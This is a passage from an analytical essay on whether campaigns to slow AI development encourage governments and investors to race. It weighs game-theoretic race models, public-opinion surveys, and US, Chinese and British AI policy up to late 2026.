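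To isolate the campaign's effect, one would need to find investors who had heard the warnings but not heard of ChatGPT, and there can't be many. It is also hard to separate the effects by date, because the pause letter came only a few weeks after GPT-4. And an effect could be large in dollars but impossible to see in the totals. If campaigners were responsible for 1 percent of that $30 billion round, they brought in $300 million, more than twice Anthropic's entire 2021 round. The total would look much the same if they had instead frightened off 1 percent.

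### A different regret

About a year after Grace's post appeared, one reviewer guessed that it had been very influential, since many people in the AI safety community had taken up slowing AI as a goal around the time it was published. Another remembered suggesting to Yudkowsky in 2021 that they make dangerous AI research embarrassing, and thought he had answered that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer had come to disagree, because genetically engineering humans could have become a glamorous field but didn't.

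The reviewer who thought the post so influential called most of its arguments good and ranked it among the most important of 2022, but regretted that the campaigns that followed had come to rely more on rhetoric. In the reviewer's view, the arguments that caught on were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance, and anyone who applied them consistently would also have to oppose much other technology. The reviewer was tempted to ally with people who held these views, and thought doing so was probably right, but found it hard to stay in an alliance without absorbing its beliefs.

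Such an alliance might work. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes how public outrage at various harms could unite people against the AI companies, produce regulations that slow them down, and make supporting the industry politically damaging for the government.

Bad reasoning is a real drawback of campaigning, but the salience objection is about a different one, that campaigns draw more people into building AI. Reducing one problem can even worsen the other. Investors learn almost nothing about superintelligence from a campaign about copyright, so it should attract few new builders, however little its arguments have to do with extinction. MIRI's blunt approach avoids the reviewer's complaint because its staff give the reason they actually believe, but they also have to tell every listener that superintelligence may be coming.

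## Does the warning make people and governments race or hold back?

A government that believes a warning about superintelligence must still decide whether to build it. The second premise of the salience objection is that enough listeners will choose to build, fund or race. That choice depends mostly on how much they think the first builder would gain and how likely they think the technology is to kill everyone. A campaign to slow AI probably raises both estimates.

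### Grace's race games

In her 2022 post, Grace worked through a simple model of an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit of wealth, and a player who builds while the other doesn't takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up one unit poorer than if neither had.

To make the game more like AI, Grace added a chance that building destroys everything. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both players lose ten units, and otherwise the arms race plays out as before. She worked out the case where *p* is 50 percent, but the expected payoffs are easy to write down for any *p*:

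| A player who | if the other builds | if the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| builds | −10*p* − 1 | 9 − 20*p* |
| doesn't build | −10 | 0 |

If the other player holds off, building is better only when *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, a player who holds off is certain to lose ten units, because either the builder takes them or everyone loses them. Building is then better until *p* reaches 0.9. So a player should always build when *p* is below 0.45, never build when it is above 0.9, and in between do whatever the other player does.

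Grace's 50 percent falls in between, where two players who trust each other can both hold off without a treaty, because neither gains by racing while the other waits. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, makes the same point with an example in which a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has a strong reason to race if it expects its rival to race, but could easily prefer to go slowly if its rival does too. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst of an opponent can be self-fulfilling.

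Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the opponent cares only about speed, and half of each side's safety work also protects the other side. Even so, the best policy is to go as slowly as possible. She admits that the models are flawed and claims only that it isn't obvious anyone should race.

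### When the prize looks bigger

Grace fixed the prize at ten units, but the salience objection is about campaigns that make the prize look bigger. An extension that is not in her post covers this by making a lone builder's prize *V* units and leaving all the losses unchanged. The expected value of building alone is then (1 − *p*)*V* − 10*p* − 1.

When *p* is 0.5 and *V* is 10, the payoff is −1, so a government won't start a race. If a campaigner then convinces the government that AGI is worth twice as much as it had thought, *V* rises to 20, the payoff rises to +4, and the government starts building. If the campaigner also gets the government to raise *p* to 0.7, the payoff falls to −2 and the government holds off again, provided its rival does too.

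More generally, starting a race is worthwhile when *p* is below (*V* − 1)/(*V* + 10). That threshold is 0.63 when the prize, *V*, is 20 and about 0.82 when it is 50. To discourage racing, a campaign that makes AI sound more impressive therefore also has to make it sound more frightening.

In this model, news of AI's power can start a race by making the prize bigger, but it doesn't affect the decision to join a race that someone else has started. Two builders cancel each other out and neither collects *V*, so the threshold for joining stays at 0.9 however big the prize is. Anyone who thinks the race was well under way by 2023 therefore has less reason to worry about what campaigners have said since.

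Frightening only one side is also not enough. With the prize back at 10, a government that puts *p* at 0.3 will build whatever its rival does. Even if its rival puts *p* at 0.7, the rival will build too, because 0.7 is still below the 0.9 needed for it to hold back.

So the dispute is over which number a campaign changes more. Stein-Perlman worries that listeners grasp AI's power before its risk, which would mean that *V* changes first.

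*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds another belief that matters, whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that each state will stick to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If uncertainty about the technology doubles, the threshold falls to 0.8 times. A campaign that moves states from believing superintelligence might be possible to believing it is coming could therefore make a pause harder to sustain.

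The paper itself is more hopeful, arguing that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But much of its evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of its seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

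### What audiences take from the message

Survey experiments can show which beliefs a message changes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the largest such study, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

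In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. That rating mixes the two beliefs, since an AI capable of wiping out humanity is both powerful and dangerous. People in one experiment also said how powerful they thought AI was. Those answers would be more useful here, but the article doesn't report them. It is about whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and the results showed no consistent sign that it does.

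An older experiment, described in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), tested messages about racing on 2,000 American adults. The researchers told everyone that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, then gave some of them a short news article. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same GovAI study, reports that an article urging America to invest heavily and stay ahead made little difference. One that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war cut agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, but one that quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk had little effect. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive than Hawking, or one of the results was a fluke. In any case, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and its warnings were about war, not about AI that nobody can control.

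Most people will never build AI, so it would be more useful to know how experts respond. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read short texts on AI safety. They became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to show that the reading caused it.

Ambitious young people may be harder to alarm than voters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares polls on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. In July 2023, 70 percent of US voters agreed with it, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The polls differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion. If the gap is real, it is a problem for campaigners, because a Harvard undergraduate is surely more likely than the average voter to start an AI company.

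Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to recruit people for restraint. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The paper recommends campaigning on such everyday concerns instead.

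The result that looks most like the second premise comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support, though the researchers had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive.

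One suggested explanation for the link between perceived risk and support for military AI is that some people fear AI because it is powerful, expect other states to use it, and conclude that their own military needs it too. Alternatively, people who call AI risky may simply think it is important. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't show that warnings caused anyone's support. The link is also much weaker than the one between perceived benefits and support, which was 0.45 points. The questions about risk covered unemployment and voter manipulation as well as threats to humanity's existence.

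RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 2,000 Americans. Those more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it, but were no more worried about China taking the lead. People can want their country to lead without wanting it to race whatever the consequences. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if these gave China the lead.

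None of these studies measures whether a warning makes anyone invest in AI, build it or race. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closest. It gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. Good news increased support for subsidising AI adoption and reduced support for regulating AI. So messages can change what people want governments to spend, but good news about the environment is very different from a warning of extinction. It would be much more informative to give investors or officials a slowdown campaigner's pitch and then track what they fund.

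### What would a convinced government do?

Landau-Taylor blames warnings about AI for the founding of the leading labs, and expects them to push governments into developing it too. If activists convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he says, it will fund and organise the research for military purposes rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology it came to believe in over the past hundred years. The same researchers would do the same work in military labs while "mouthing platitudes about 'safety'".

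"Every" is too strong, or at least depends on what counts as powerful. Grace lists technologies that countries have barely pursued, for ethical or safety reasons. The most interesting is the genetic modification of humans, which could make a country more competitive, yet governments have held back without an explicit agreement. Landau-Taylor could fairly answer that AI looks more like a weapon than cloning does. But he also argues that American government has been getting steadily less competent. If so, putting it in charge of AI research might slow the research down.

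Gideon Futerman, who has written about why racing to superintelligence would be self-defeating, predicted in 2025 that governments moderately aware of superintelligence would be the most dangerous and fully aware ones the safest. In his view, a government that hardly thinks about superintelligence can still slow AI because voters are angry about ordinary harms such as lost jobs. A moderately aware government realises that superintelligence might bring lasting dominance over its rivals, but sees the main threat as China and not the AI itself. National security then overrides the ordinary worries, and the government races. Futerman calls this middle stage the "valley of doom". Only a fully aware government understands that superintelligence could destroy it no matter who builds it, and therefore wants a verified treaty or some other way to stop everyone from building it.

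The extended version of Grace's game follows the same pattern. The government does nothing when the prize is 10 and *p* is 0.5, starts building when the prize doubles, and stops again when *p* reaches 0.7. A campaign might do harm if it runs out of money halfway.

Futerman's main example of valley thinking is "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the risk to humanity's existence but wanted America to speed up. In the essay, he warned that China's Communist Party would wake up to AGI and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer. He then started a hedge fund that invests in computing and energy and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

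He understood the risk half of the argument and still argued for racing, so he is a difficult case for anyone who thinks people race only because they missed that half. In Grace's game, a player who puts *p* between 0.45 and 0.9 and is sure the other side will build should build as well, so his conclusion depends heavily on what China will do. But his essay openly argued for a race, so it's hard to blame slowdown campaigners for its influence.

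Futerman admitted that even full awareness might not be safe. An American government that fully understood the danger might still suspect China of hiding a data centre and decide that stopping was too dangerous. But he doubted that Washington was in the valley yet, because its talk of a race was mostly about technology in general, not a struggle for survival.

### Where Washington's race came from

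The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 seems at first to prove Landau-Taylor right. Its first line says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposes removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, and having the government buy more AI, especially for the Department of Defense.

But several key officials didn't believe AGI was close. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning the race meant the world running on American technology. Landau-Taylor predicted that people convinced about superintelligence would take over the research, but the Trump administration wanted to sell chips and software, which supports Futerman's view of the talk of a race.

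Transformer attributes talk of an AI race with China largely to industry. Such talk took off in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition to argue against regulation in 2018, and the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used it to argue for more military spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase gives some support to Landau-Taylor's prediction about military research, but the pressure for the money came from people selling AI rather than people warning against it.

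The Biden administration is better evidence for the second premise. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Transformer links the policy to several advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT, senior officials took up the idea that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Some of their advice came from organisations funded by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which is also Transformer's main funder, so the site had little to gain from making this connection.

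So people who feared AI helped shape a policy of racing, or at least of slowing a rival. Slowdown campaigning can't have caused the chip restrictions, though, because they came two months before Grace's post and five months before the pause letter. The same administration also ordered AI developers to share their safety test results, so its officials had evidently heard the part of the message about danger too.

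Campaigners can also provoke talk of an AI race without convincing anyone that AI is powerful, because their opponents need a counterargument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes fear of falling behind as a powerful political argument against regulation. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". This is a real drawback of campaigning, but it comes from backlash rather than salience.

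Talk of an AI race may also help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. When the Action Plan came out during a conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant complained that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

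### Proposals to hold back

By late 2026, there were many proposals for restraint. *AI 2040*, the plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, was itself a piece of campaigning. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. Axios also remarked that the Trump administration had "just" come around to the idea of AI safety. It didn't say what had changed the administration's mind, and improvements in AI over the previous year are at least as plausible a cause as the essays published in that time.

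Congress has been considering stronger measures. Another Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow, which is close to what slowdown campaigners want. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objected that the act would also outlaw existing systems.

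None of the four was law by early December. Of the four, campaigners seem most likely to have influenced the ban, because the Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition on superintelligence less than a year earlier, in October 2025. But the campaign may explain what the bill says better than why legislators introduced it in 2026, since they could also see for themselves how much AI had improved.

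Britain is a better test of Landau-Taylor's prediction, because he names its government as one where AI's critics were filling key positions. In 2023 the government responded to the warnings by hosting a summit on AI safety and founding an institute to study the risks. It didn't start a British Manhattan Project, though that may only be because it lacked the money.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would commit countries to human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he gave AI progress as his reason, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. But three years of safety work inside government had presumably made it easier for him to take that possibility seriously. The compact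 is about keeping control of AI, which needn't involve slowing it down.

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). This resembles what campaigners have asked for, but OpenAI was suggesting limits even before the pause letter, so it didn't need to get the idea from them. Campaigners may have made the idea more respectable since then. Brockman had not become an obvious ally of theirs, either. In August 2025 he had helped to launch a political fund, which raised over $100 million, to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that might help China get ahead.
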